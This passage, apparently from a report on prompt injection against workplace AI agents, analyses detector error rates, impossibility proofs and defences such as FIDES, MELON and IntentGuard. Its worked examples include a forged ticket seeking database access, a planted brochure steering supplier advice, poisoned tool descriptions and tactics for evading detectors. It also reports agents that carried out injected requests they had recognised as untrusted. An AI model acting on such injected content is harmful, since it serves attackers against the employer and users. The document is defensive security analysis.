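The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common injected recommendations are, which nobody has measured for workplace advice. If 100 of the 10,000 recommendations were injected, nearly half the alerts would be real, with 90 real and 99 false. The share depends just as much on the false alarm rate. Biswas set his classifiers to flag 1% of harmless prompts, but the larger Prompt Guard 2 model then flagged 15% of harmless documents. At that rate, with 10 injected recommendations, there would be about 1,500 false alarms, and only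 one alert in about 170 would be real.

The assumed catch rate of 90% is also optimistic for plausible advice. The Prompt Guard versions were close to guessing on the paired emails. A detector that guessed would flag honest and injected recommendations equally often, so its alerts would not help the company tell them apart.

A detector may still be useful even if only one in twelve of its alerts is real. If an employee needed ten minutes to check each alert, checking all 109 would take about 18 hours, or two hours for each injected recommendation found. That could be worthwhile for advice about access to a customer database, but not for advice about stationery. Alerts with this error rate would be a poor basis for blocking the agent automatically or accusing a supplier of fraud.

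BEC-Guard, the email fraud detector, overcame a similar problem with a second stage that examined a different kind of evidence. An alert about an agent's advice also needs a second check that uses a different kind of evidence. Another classifier reading the same support ticket is likely to make the same errors as the first, but a record of who wrote the ticket, or of what the user had authorised, could add new information.

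## The argument that some cases cannot be told apart

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no detector, however good, can get every case right, because an honest situation and an attacked one may present exactly the same evidence. They start from a theory of privacy and end with a short proof. The proof is correct, but how much it should worry an employer depends on what the employer can check and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

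### Contextual integrity

The theory is *contextual integrity*, which the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). It holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of its setting. A patient who describes an illness to a doctor loses no privacy, but the doctor would break a norm of healthcare by passing the same information to the patient's prospective employer.

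Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes such norms with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information may pass, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty. Leaving out any of the five can hide a change that matters. For example, a street camera changes the transmission principle, because people can see a passer-by looking at them but can't see who is watching through the camera. Defending the camera on the grounds that any passer-by could see the same people overlooks this change.

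Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same parameters to an agent's actions. The table shows how they apply to the invented request to give a reporting program's account access to the whole customer database.

| Parameter | Question about the action | Honest request | Attacked request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who started the request? | A colleague who uses the report | Someone who has stolen the account's password |
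| Receiver | Who benefits from the action? | The reporting program | The reporting program and the thief |
| Subject | Whose data does it affect? | The customers | The customers |
| Type of information | What does the request cover? | Read access to the whole database | Read access to the whole database |
| Transmission principle | What authorises it? | A colleague's need for the data at work | Nothing, because the thief has no right to the data |

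The database administrator can see what the request covers and whose data it affects, but may have only the support ticket as evidence of the other three parameters. The thief needs to make the ticket imply values for them that would justify the access if they were true.

An attacker can also target the judgement that comes after the parameters. Nissenbaum allows a flow to break an established norm if the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting justify it. Without this allowance, the theory would oppose every new practice. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that asks an agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and might leave. Confirming the meeting helps the user if this story is true, but the story is itself the attack if the sender made it up.

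Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that much of the work applying the theory to language models ignores its basic tenets. Extending the theory from personal information to actions in general is a stretch, since a permission is not itself a flow of information. But the proof requires only some standard for deciding whether an action is appropriate, not the theory's five parameters.

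### Two situations with the same evidence

The proof compares an honest situation with an attacked one. It uses the following symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the access example |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | The action under consideration | Granting access to the whole database |
| *w*⁺ | A situation in which the action is appropriate | A colleague wrote the ticket |
| *w*⁻ | A situation that an attacker can create, in which the action is inappropriate | The thief wrote the ticket |
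| *V* | The available checks, including the budget for them | Looking at the error log |
| *z* | Information that the checks have verified | The report did fail |
| *u* | Information that remains unverified | The ticket's account of who needs the access and why |
| *O* | Everything observed before the decision, meaning *z* and *u* together | The log and the ticket |
| *π* | The policy, which gives the probability of taking an action after each observation | How the administrator responds to such requests |

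Suppose that the two situations produce the same observation, *o*. The policy can respond only to what the administrator observes, so it grants access with the same probability, *q*, in both:

$$O_V(w^+) = O_V(w^-) = o, \qquad q = \pi_V(o, a)$$

In the attacked situation, granting access is the mistake, and it happens with probability *q*. In the honest situation, refusing is the mistake, and it happens with probability 1 − *q*. Therefore

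$$P(\text{error in } w^-) + P(\text{error in } w^+) = q + (1 - q) = 1$$

The probability of error must be at least 50% in at least one of the two situations. An administrator who grants every such request never lets an honest colleague down but always helps the thief. One who refuses every request has the opposite problem, and one who tosses a coin has a 50% chance of error in each situation.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof concerns an agent deciding whether to act, but it applies equally to a person deciding whether to follow an agent's advice. A more capable decision-maker with the same information faces the same trade-off, because the observation already includes the agent's memory, the earlier conversation and the results of every check. The proof helps explain why Prompt Guard did little better than guessing on the paired emails.

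The forged permissions that fooled the email assistant are an example of this trade-off. If the assistant accepted permission only directly from the user, it would resist the forgeries, but it would also ignore a genuine message from the user that a colleague forwarded.

### The cost of each mistake

The two errors add up to 1, but they rarely cost the same. Suppose that 1 in 100 requests like the one for database access is injected. Granting an injected request costs the company 500 hours of work, refusing an honest one costs 2 hours, and a check that always gives the right answer costs 1 hour. These figures are invented. With *b* as the base rate and *c* as the cost of the check, the average cost per request is

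$$\text{grant: } 500b \qquad\quad \text{refuse: } 2(1-b) \qquad\quad \text{check: } c$$

Always granting access therefore leads to an average loss of 5 hours per request, compared with 1.98 hours for always refusing and 1 hour for always checking. Granting half the requests at random would lose an average of 3.49 hours, more than refusing them all. The best choice depends on the base rate.

| Injected requests | Always grant | Always refuse | Always check | Cheapest |
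|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 1 | Grant |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1 | Grant |
| 1 in 500 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 | Grant or check |
| 1 in 100 | 5.00 | 1.98 | 1 | Check |
| 1 in 10 | 50.00 | 1.80 | 1 | Check |
| 6 in 10 | 300.00 | 0.80 | 1 | Refuse |

A quicker check is worth running even when attacks are rarer. If the check took 15 minutes instead of an hour, it would be worth running once more than 1 request in 2,000 was injected. A check that took more than about two hours would never be worth running, because at any base rate the company would lose less time by either granting every request or refusing every request. If a wrongful grant lost the company 50 hours instead of 500, granting every request would be the best choice at a base rate of 1 in 100.

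The relevant base rate is the share of injected requests among those that look the same to the administrator. This could be much higher or lower than the share among all requests. The company's policy can also change it, since granting every request gives attackers a reason to try more often.

Real checks are sometimes wrong. If this one were wrong for 5% of honest requests and 5% of injected ones, the average loss would rise from 1 hour to about 1.35 hours. Checking would still lead to a smaller loss than refusing everything, as long as the error rate stayed below about 14%.

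In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) prove a similar result for an assistant that can ask its user a question before updating its memory. They assume that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that honest and planted statements are equally common. Asking is then worthwhile if the penalty for asking plus the chance of a wrong answer is lower than the error rate of the best decision without asking. They also assume that an attacker cannot corrupt the user's answer, and they acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the answer's assumed accuracy.

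### A limit on every detector

Honest and injected advice don't have to be identical for detection to be difficult. A similar limit applies when they merely overlap. The usual measure of the overlap is the *total variation distance*, which *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) gives for human and machine-written text. For honest advice *H* and injected advice *J*, it is

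$$\text{TV}(H, J) = \max_E \left| P_H(E) - P_J(E) \right|$$

Here *E* is any feature, or combination of features, that a detector could look for. The distance is the largest possible gap between how often *E* occurs in honest advice and how often it occurs in injected advice. It is 0 if every *E* is equally common in both kinds of advice, and 1 if some *E* always occurs in one kind and never in the other.

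Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use a standard statistical result called Le Cam's lemma, which applies to any detector:

$$\text{false alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} \geq 1 - \text{TV}(H, J)$$

When the distance is 0, the two error rates add up to at least 1, as in the proof about two identical situations. The detector in the earlier example caught 90% of injected recommendations and flagged 1% of honest ones, which is possible only if the distance is at least 0.89.

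The experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a seller steered a shopping agent, shows how much the distance depends on the information the detector has. In one simulated environment, the distance would be 0.569 for a detector given only the product the agent recommended (99.8% of steered runs minus 42.9% of honest ones), so the detector's error rates would add up to at least 43.1%. If the detector were also told whether the agent cited the user's own information, the distance would rise to 0.996 and the total could fall to 0.4%.

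There is a matching limit on the AUROC. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that

$$\text{AUROC} \leq \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

At a distance of 0.2, even the best possible detector cannot score above 0.68. The paper is about telling AI-written text from human writing, but the proof holds for any two sources of text. The proof also means that an attacker can weaken every detector by imitating honest examples more closely. In the paper's experiments, the estimated distance between human and machine text shrank as the language models grew larger.

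### Imitating a change of mind

Hossain and colleagues apply the same limit to memory poisoning. When their assistant reads a statement that contradicts a stored preference, it has to decide whether the user has changed their mind or an attacker planted the statement. For example, a purchasing assistant might have a note that the company prefers Supplier A, then read that the company now prefers Supplier B.

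A simple rule might consider only which channel the statement came through and how long ago the user last confirmed the old preference. Hossain and colleagues prove that such a rule's two error rates add up to at least 1 minus the smallest distance an attacker can achieve on those two facts. An attacker may be able to choose a moment when a real change of mind would be plausible. The user can also bring the attacker's words into their own channel by pasting in part of a doctored document.

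Looking at the whole history can help distinguish two statements that arrive through the same channel after the same delay, because only one may fit a pattern the user has shown before. More information can never make the best possible rule worse against a particular attacker, although a real system may use that information badly.

Hossain and colleagues tested this in simulated conversations. A filter that trusted only the user's channel let through 43.6% of the attacks that the user had unknowingly pasted in. Their own system, CAPTURE, also used the history and let through 17.5%. Across all attacks, the filter let through 20.0% and CAPTURE let through 11.5%. CAPTURE also accepted more genuine changes of mind (83.5%, compared with 74.1%).

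CAPTURE lost its security advantage over the filter when the attacker could practise on a copy of CAPTURE and reword the planted statements. The attack success rate per attempt rose to 24.7% against CAPTURE and 22.1% against the filter, a difference that could be due to chance. CAPTURE still handled honest users better, so the history was still useful. But tests with attackers who had not studied CAPTURE made it look more secure than it was.

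### Whether identical situations exist

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their theorem applies if an honest situation and an attacked one look the same, but does not prove that such a pair exists in any particular company. Whether one exists depends on what the company can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. A reliable check that gives different answers in the two situations lets the company tell them apart.

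They also argue, less formally, that attackers can invent unlimited situations, while each check covers only some. They expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision. This is plausible for claims about events outside the company, such as what a client said on the phone. It is less convincing for access requests, because the employer runs the accounts and the ticket system and could record who wrote each ticket. In the access example, the two situations look the same partly because the administrator has checked so little.

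Even when a harmful message has an identical honest counterpart, the honest one may be rare. Few colleagues have a good reason to forward a message in which the user gives an assistant permission to act. If an employer refuses all such requests, attackers lose a useful method and hardly any honest work suffers. Refusal would disrupt much more honest work when attackers can imitate everyday messages, such as a complaint about a failed report.

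The theorem also assumes that someone can say which actions are appropriate. That is fairly easy when a thief gains access to customer data, but harder with the packaging contract, because Supplier B might be the best choice even though a brochure planted the recommendation. If choosing Supplier B is appropriate in both situations, the theorem does not apply. The company has not made a bad purchase, though it may still object to how the brochure influenced its assistant.

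### A proof about filters that rewrite prompts

Another impossibility proof concerns filters that rewrite text before a model reads it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) consider a filter that leaves every safe prompt unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. They treat prompts as points in a continuous space and assume that a danger score changes smoothly across it. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold.

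Bhatt and colleagues prove that such a filter cannot make every prompt safe. Some prompt sits exactly at the threshold, with safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The filter leaves those safe prompts unchanged, and because its rewrites cannot jump suddenly, it must leave this prompt unchanged too. The prompt's score therefore stays at the threshold, and a safe prompt must score below it. They checked their proofs with the proof checker Lean.

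This result is narrower than its title might suggest. A prompt exactly at the threshold may do little harm, and the proof that clearly unsafe prompts also get through works only if the danger rises steeply enough near the threshold. The result does not cover detectors that block text, filters on the model's output, changes to the model's training, or human review. A company could avoid the limit by blocking suspicious emails instead of rewriting them, but it would still face the trade-off that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe, because blocking an honest request is one of the two errors they count.

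### Looking at many decisions together

A company may be able to detect a pattern even if it can't judge any single recommendation. Suppose an honest agent would recommend Supplier B for 50% of purchases and a steered agent would recommend it for 60%. The distance for a single purchase is only 0.1. The table shows what happens if the company counts the recommendations for Supplier B over many similar, independent purchases and flags the agent when the count is too high.

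| Purchases reviewed | Flag the agent if it recommends Supplier B | Chance of flagging an honest agent | Chance of missing a steered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once | 50% | 40% |
| 100 | At least 55 times | 18% | 13% |
| 400 | At least 220 times | 3% | 2% |
| 1,000 | At least 550 times | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Chakraborty and colleagues make this point about AI-written text, using the example of an investigator who collects many posts from one social media account. If the distance for one sample is δ, they calculate that a detector needs about

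$$n = \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta^2}\,\log\frac{1}{1-A}\right)$$

samples to reach an AUROC of *A*, where Ω means that the number grows at least this fast. Detection is therefore possible with enough samples whenever the two sources differ at all.

The number of purchases needed can become impractical. If the attacker steered the agent on only one purchase in ten, the distance would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and the company would need about 100 times as many purchases according to the formula. The company also needs to know how often an honest agent would recommend Supplier B. If the supplier has just cut its prices, an honest agent might recommend it 60% of the time too.

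Patterns are most useful against attackers who need repeated success, such as a company that plants recommendations of itself in thousands of assistants. The maker of an assistant could look for these patterns across its customers, even if each customer sees only one recommendation. But a thief who wants access to a database needs to succeed only once, and would have the customer records before there was a pattern to find.

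### What imitation costs the attacker

An attacker who imitates honest advice may have to give up some of the benefit, but may lose little if only the wording needs to change. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* describes tests on text with a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate caught 99.8% of watermarked texts before paraphrasing, but fewer than 20% after five rounds with an automatic paraphrasing tool. In a separate review, people judged that 70% of the tool's paraphrases preserved the content to a high standard.

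An attacker loses more by imitating ordinary advice if the feature that gives the attack away also makes it work. In the shopping experiment, personal reasons were a strong sign of steering in one environment, but they were also persuasive. With GPT-5 as the user, a seller who stopped asking the agent for such reasons to avoid suspicion would have lost almost half of the sales.

In the access example, the thief loses nothing by imitating the honest agent, because the honest agent also recommends opening the whole database. The company could change that by making narrower requests normal. If colleagues usually asked for only the tables that a report could not open, a request for the whole database would stand out. A thief who copied the usual request would get only those tables.

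## Checks on origin, authority and consequences

A company that can't tell honest advice from injected advice by reading it can still check where the advice came from, whether the source had any right to influence the agent, and how much damage the advice could do. Developers have built several such checks into agents, but have mostly tested them on agents that take actions themselves. The checks often work less well when the agent only makes a recommendation.

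### Labels on untrusted material

*Information-flow control* labels every piece of data and passes that label on to whatever the agent produces from the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that works this way. In the service-account example, FIDES would take these steps.

1. The administrator asks why the nightly report is failing, and the system labels the request as trusted.
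2. The agent reads the support tickets. The system labels them as untrusted because an attacker could have written one.
3. The model's next output depends on both the request and the tickets, so it gets the stricter label.
4. If the agent tries to grant the access, an ordinary program checks the label. Granting access requires a trusted label, so the program blocks the action or asks a person.

For an output *z* that depends on *x* and *y*, the rule in the third step is

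$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad T \sqcup U = U$$

where ℓ is a label, *T* means trusted, *U* means untrusted, and ⊔ picks the stricter of two labels. The program in the fourth step looks only at labels, so the thief could not get past it by wording the ticket more cleverly.

An honest ticket would also get the untrusted label, so a simple version of this system would block a lot of legitimate work. FIDES reduces this blocking by replacing untrusted text with a placeholder before it reaches the main model. The main model can pass the placeholder to a tool or send a narrow question about the hidden text to a second model, which has no tools. In one example, a user wants to book a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. The second model processes the reviews and returns only true or false, and the main model books the room if the result is true.

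A true-or-false answer has no room for a planted command, but it can still convey a false rating, which would be enough to win the booking. The same problem arises if the question is whether Supplier B made the best offer.

CaMeL, the system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, also hides untrusted text from the main model. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL is stricter than FIDES because its plan cannot depend on what the tools return. A FIDES agent can choose to read the hidden text, but is then more restricted in what it may do.

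### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, pairing each user task with every attacker goal in the same application. With GPT-4o as the model, an ordinary agent carried out the attacker's goal in 152 cases. FIDES did so in 21 cases without the policy checks and in none with them.

The result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues treated a type of field, such as the body of an email, as untrusted if at least one attack in the test used it. A company has to decide which fields to trust before it sees the attacks. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if any transaction looked suspicious. The agent saw a large payment and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The system allowed this because it treated amounts and dates as trusted, even though the sender of a payment chooses the amount.

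The checks also block some legitimate work. The table shows the share of user tasks that agents running on OpenAI's o1 model completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels or checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Labels and checks, with nothing hidden | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

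Averaged over the four applications, FIDES completed 61% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Many of its failures in banking were by design, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES did better with o1 than with the older GPT-4o, so newer models might reduce the loss further, but they can't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

### When the agent only gives advice

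FIDES treats a reply to the user as inconsequential by default and does not check it. If the agent tells the administrator to open the whole database, the message goes through, and the administrator may act on it.

AgentDojo includes an attack of this kind, in which planted text makes a travel assistant recommend a particular place. Costa and colleagues do not count this as a successful injection, because it neither changes the agent's plan nor reveals private data. They state that FIDES does not protect against it. The recommendation still carries an untrusted label, which an employer could show to the user or use to block the reply. Costa and colleagues warn that allowing only trusted text in replies could make the agent much less useful.

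An "untrusted" label on recommendations that draw on outside text is a weak signal by itself. If 90% of an agent's honest recommendations and all of its injected ones drew on such text, the label would be only 1.1 times as common among injected recommendations as among honest ones, and employees would soon learn to ignore it.

A more detailed label would help, such as the one Costa and colleagues describe, which lists everyone who could have written the data. If Alice, Bob and Carol could edit one document and Bob, Carol and Dave another, the label on a summary of both would list all four people. For the database recommendation, the administrator would see who could have written the tickets and could ask why one of those people wanted wider access. With dozens of tickets, the list would become too long to use, but some newer methods identify the few passages that influenced the answer and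 keep only their labels.

Labels offer less protection in the other two examples. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude poisoned ones. The helpdesk tool's description would therefore count as trusted, and the system might let the agent itself turn off the second login factor. In the supplier example, the assistant's memory would have to keep the brochure's "untrusted" label for months. If it lost the label when it stored the entry, the bias towards Supplier B would look like the company's own preference.

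### Rerunning the agent with part of its input missing

Another approach is to find out what caused the agent's decision. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this by removing the user's request and keeping the outside material.

1. The agent reads the material and proposes an action, such as granting access.
2. The system runs the model again with the same material but a neutral request, which is to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
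3. The system compares the tool calls from the two runs. If they are similar, it stops the agent, because the agent would apparently have taken that action whatever the user had asked.

Zhu and colleagues tested the MELON defence on AgentDojo with 629 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal. With GPT-4o, the strongest of four attacks succeeded in 51.0% of combinations without a defence and 0.95% with MELON. When there was no attack, MELON reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed from 80.4% to 68.0%.

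MELON also raised false alarms on nine of the 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues reasonably argue that these tasks are real security risks, but an employer would still have to deal with nine interruptions when nobody had planted malicious instructions.

MELON assumes that an injected action depends on the planted text and hardly at all on the user's request, which is often untrue of plausible injections. Suppose the thief's ticket gives no instruction and only lists the tables that the report supposedly needs. With the neutral request, the agent would only summarise the ticket, but with the administrator's request, it might grant the access to fix the report. MELON would raise no alarm because the two runs would differ.

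MELON has a more basic problem with advice, because it compares only tool calls. Of the 66 missed attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined, 48 worked through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. When the comparison also included the written replies, the success rate of the strongest attack rose from 0.95% to 17.3%, because the two runs often worded their replies differently even when they took the same harmful action. An employer might do better to compare only the conclusion, such as the name of the recommended supplier.

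Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error rate when the system repeats the comparison with *n* different neutral requests and averages the similarity scores. If harmless actions have an average score of μ and the alarm threshold is θ, then

$$\text{false alarm rate} \leq e^{-2n(\theta-\mu)^2}$$

With 100 requests, a threshold of 0.5 and an average of 0.3, the limit is about 0.03%. The proof requires the comparisons to be independent, which is doubtful when one model makes them all from the same material. Running the model 100 extra times for each action would also be expensive.

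MELON does much worse against attackers who adapt to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with six adaptive methods on 40 cases in which the unprotected model was vulnerable. On a small Qwen model, the average attack success rate was 20.8% with MELON and 32.1% without it. On a small Llama model, MELON made no useful difference (14.6% and 14.2%).

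### Leaving out the suspect source

It may be more natural to keep the user's request and remove one source at a time. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) does this whenever an agent is about to take a privileged action. It measures how much the user's request and each piece of outside material contribute to the decision. If a piece contributes more than the request, the system cleans it before the agent continues. *AttriGuard* (2026) also looks for the causes of each tool call, on the grounds that attackers can always reword a text but still need the agent to act on it.

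In the supplier example, the company could delete the brochure's memory entry and ask the agent to compare the quotes again. If the recommendation changed, the entry must have influenced it. But removing Supplier B's quote would also change an honest recommendation, because a low price is a good reason to choose a supplier. Dependence on a source is therefore suspicious only if the source should not have influenced the recommendation. A buyer would expect the quotes to affect the decision but would have good reason to question an old note that calls one supplier reliable.

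One rerun may not be enough to show whether a text steered the agent. In one environment of the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent recommended the seller's product in about 43% of runs even without steering. A company that replaced the steering text with neutral text and reran the agent once could easily see the same recommendation and wrongly clear the text. With five independent reruns, the agent would recommend the product in all five only about 1.5% of the time.

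An attacker can also plant the same claim in two places, so that removing only one does not change the advice. If the attacker has altered the model, there is no suspect source to remove. Comparing the advice with that of an unrelated model might expose the bias, but models that have not been tampered with can disagree about suppliers too.

### Whether the advice fits the task

Some defences check whether the agent is still doing what the user wanted. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) describe one called IntentGuard in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*. The model lists the instructions it intends to follow, and the system then searches for the source of each one. If an instruction came from untrusted material, the system either alerts the user or removes the passage and runs the model again.

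On a set of web tasks, this defense reduced the success rate of an adaptive attack from 100% to 8.5% and raised no false alarms on ordinary tasks. However, the model did not always list its intentions accurately. In a test under attack on AgentDojo, it followed 30.2% of all the instructions but failed to list more than a third of those it followed (10.9% of all the instructions).

IntentGuard can detect an instruction to grant access in the thief's ticket, but it may find no instruction to list if the ticket only makes a false claim about what the report needs. An honest ticket that requests access would trigger the same alert as the thief's instruction. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document, and say the user should then mark the document as trusted.

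In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid such false alarms by separating helpful instructions from hostile ones. For example, a grammar tool might tell a writing assistant to use the active voice, which is an instruction that serves the user's task. Their classifier examines how strongly the model connects each part of the tool's output with the user's request, then labels the output as misaligned, aligned or free of instructions. On examples that GPT-4o wrote for eight kinds of application, the better version of the classifier missed at most 1% of misaligned tool outputs and had a false alarm rate that rounded to zero.

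These results don't settle whether the method works on plausible advice. Jia and colleagues define a misaligned instruction as one that tries to override the user's task, and built their examples to fit that definition. In the service-account example, wider access would help with the user's task, so the thief's ticket could count as aligned, and even a classifier that applied the definition perfectly could let it through.

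He and colleagues trained models to check the task themselves. Before each action, the model has to point out any text that tries to redirect it and explain how the action follows from the user's request alone. This reduced the success rate of the six adaptive attacks from 32.1% to 2.9% on the Qwen model, and from 14.2% to 3.75% on the Llama model.

The administrator asked why the report was failing. Wider access does not strictly follow from that question, so a model that applied the rule literally would refuse to suggest it, even when an honest colleague would. If the model instead took the question as a request for a fix, it would accept the injected suggestion. He et al. found both kinds of error in their tests. Some models rejected outside information that the user's task required, and others recognised a request as untrusted but carried it out anyway.

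Checking whether a recommendation fits the task is most useful against attackers who want something unrelated to the task. For the service account, a more useful check is to ask the person who maintains the report how much access the report needs.

### Confirming authority

To confirm that a request is authorised, an agent or employee needs evidence that the requester does not control. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention three ways to get it: checking a cryptographic signature that proves who sent a message, asking the user, and consulting outside records. Each one covers only some claims. If the thief wrote the ticket from a colleague's stolen account, a signature from that account would still be valid. A record might show that the report's owner requested access last year, but not whether they still need it.

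Ignoring all claims of approval in outside material would also block real approvals, such as an email correctly saying that the department head has approved a travel refund. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian instead suggest that the model assess the request while a separate system checks the claims behind it. For the refund, that system could look for the approval in the expenses database, which the email's sender cannot edit.

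This works best for requests that have an owner. The maintainer of the report can say which tables it reads, and the security team can say whether anyone approved a change to the login rules. The employee should find the contact independently of the request, as they would when calling a supplier to confirm new bank details. Confirming only the stated facts would achieve little, because they are true in all three matched examples.

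### Approval prompts and routine consent

Many agents ask the user to approve any action with serious consequences. If they ask too often, people stop reading the prompts, a problem that Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. They measured how far labels could reduce the number of prompts if actions whose labels satisfied the policy needed no approval. The table gives their results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. Prudentia, their own system, builds on FIDES by telling the agent about the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning.

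| System | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and policy checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia needs roughly a third as many approvals as the system that always asks. If the labels never let an injected action through without approval, injected actions would be about three times as common among the remaining approval prompts, so each prompt would deserve more attention.

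Prudentia avoids some approvals by letting the user mark a whole document as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each task. But if an attacker wrote one of those tasks, that single approval covers it too.

Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person always spots and stops an injected action. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of its requests, which is a reason to doubt that assumption but does not prove that they are careless. If only one request in 1,000 were injected, a reviewer who rejected only the injected requests would approve 99.9%. To measure how well people review requests, a company would have to insert some that it knows are unauthorised and count how many are approved, as in a simulated phishing test.

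The content of the prompt probably matters as well. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where the data came from and whether the system trusts it, using labels that an attacker cannot change. "Allow access to the customer database?" gives the administrator little information. The prompt could also show that the suggestion depends on a ticket from an account that has never worked with the report, which would tell the administrator something new, unlike a general warning to be careful.

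### Stricter review for riskier advice

Information-flow systems already vary their rules according to what an action could do. FIDES lets an agent read a calendar freely but requires a trusted label before the agent can send money, share a file or change a password. It allows an email if every recipient is entitled to see the contents and the message contains no untrusted link.

A company could apply the same rules to advice by treating a recommendation like the action it recommends. "Give the service account access to the whole database" would then need the same checks as if the agent tried to grant that access itself. FIDES could support this because, as Costa and colleagues note, it can also check its policies before the agent replies to the user. The system could deliver the advice with a list of its sources instead of blocking it, and require independent confirmation before anyone acted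 on it.

A program would have to recognise that a message recommends wider access, a payment or a weaker safeguard. This should be easier than recognising an injection, because the program needs to identify only what the agent recommends, not why. Attackers would also find it harder to disguise the advice, because a request for access that is too vague for a program to recognise may also be too vague for the administrator to act on.

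The table shows how such a review might handle the three matched examples. It is one possible design, and its effectiveness would need testing.

| Advice | Independent confirmation | A way to limit the damage | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the whole customer database to the reporting service | The report's maintainer lists the tables it needs | Grant access to those tables only, with an end date | The report may need the tables the thief wants |
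| Move the packaging contract to Supplier B | A buyer collects other quotes without using the agent | Place a trial order before signing a long contract | Supplier B may perform well, so nobody notices the bias |
| Turn off the second login factor for warehouse staff | The security team reviews the lockouts and possible alternatives | Issue temporary login devices at shift changes | Staff may press for a quicker solution |

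Narrow permissions are especially useful because they limit the damage without requiring anyone to identify the attacker. An attacker could respond by asking for a few tables at a time, so the company should also review the total access an account has built up.

A delay helps only if someone can use it to object. If the company waits a day before widening access and notifies the report's maintainer, the maintainer has time to ask who requested the change. Without the notice, the thief would get the access a day later. During the delay, the report keeps failing and the warehouse staff stay locked out, so it makes sense to reserve delays for changes that would be hard to reverse, such as exposing customer records that someone could copy.

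The packaging contract is the hardest of the three to protect in this way. It may be too small to justify a special review, and no single person can say that the recommendation is false. Before anyone asks the agent, the purchasing department could instead write down how it will weigh price, delivery and reliability. A planted brochure could still distort the facts, but it could less easily make weekly delivery the deciding factor.
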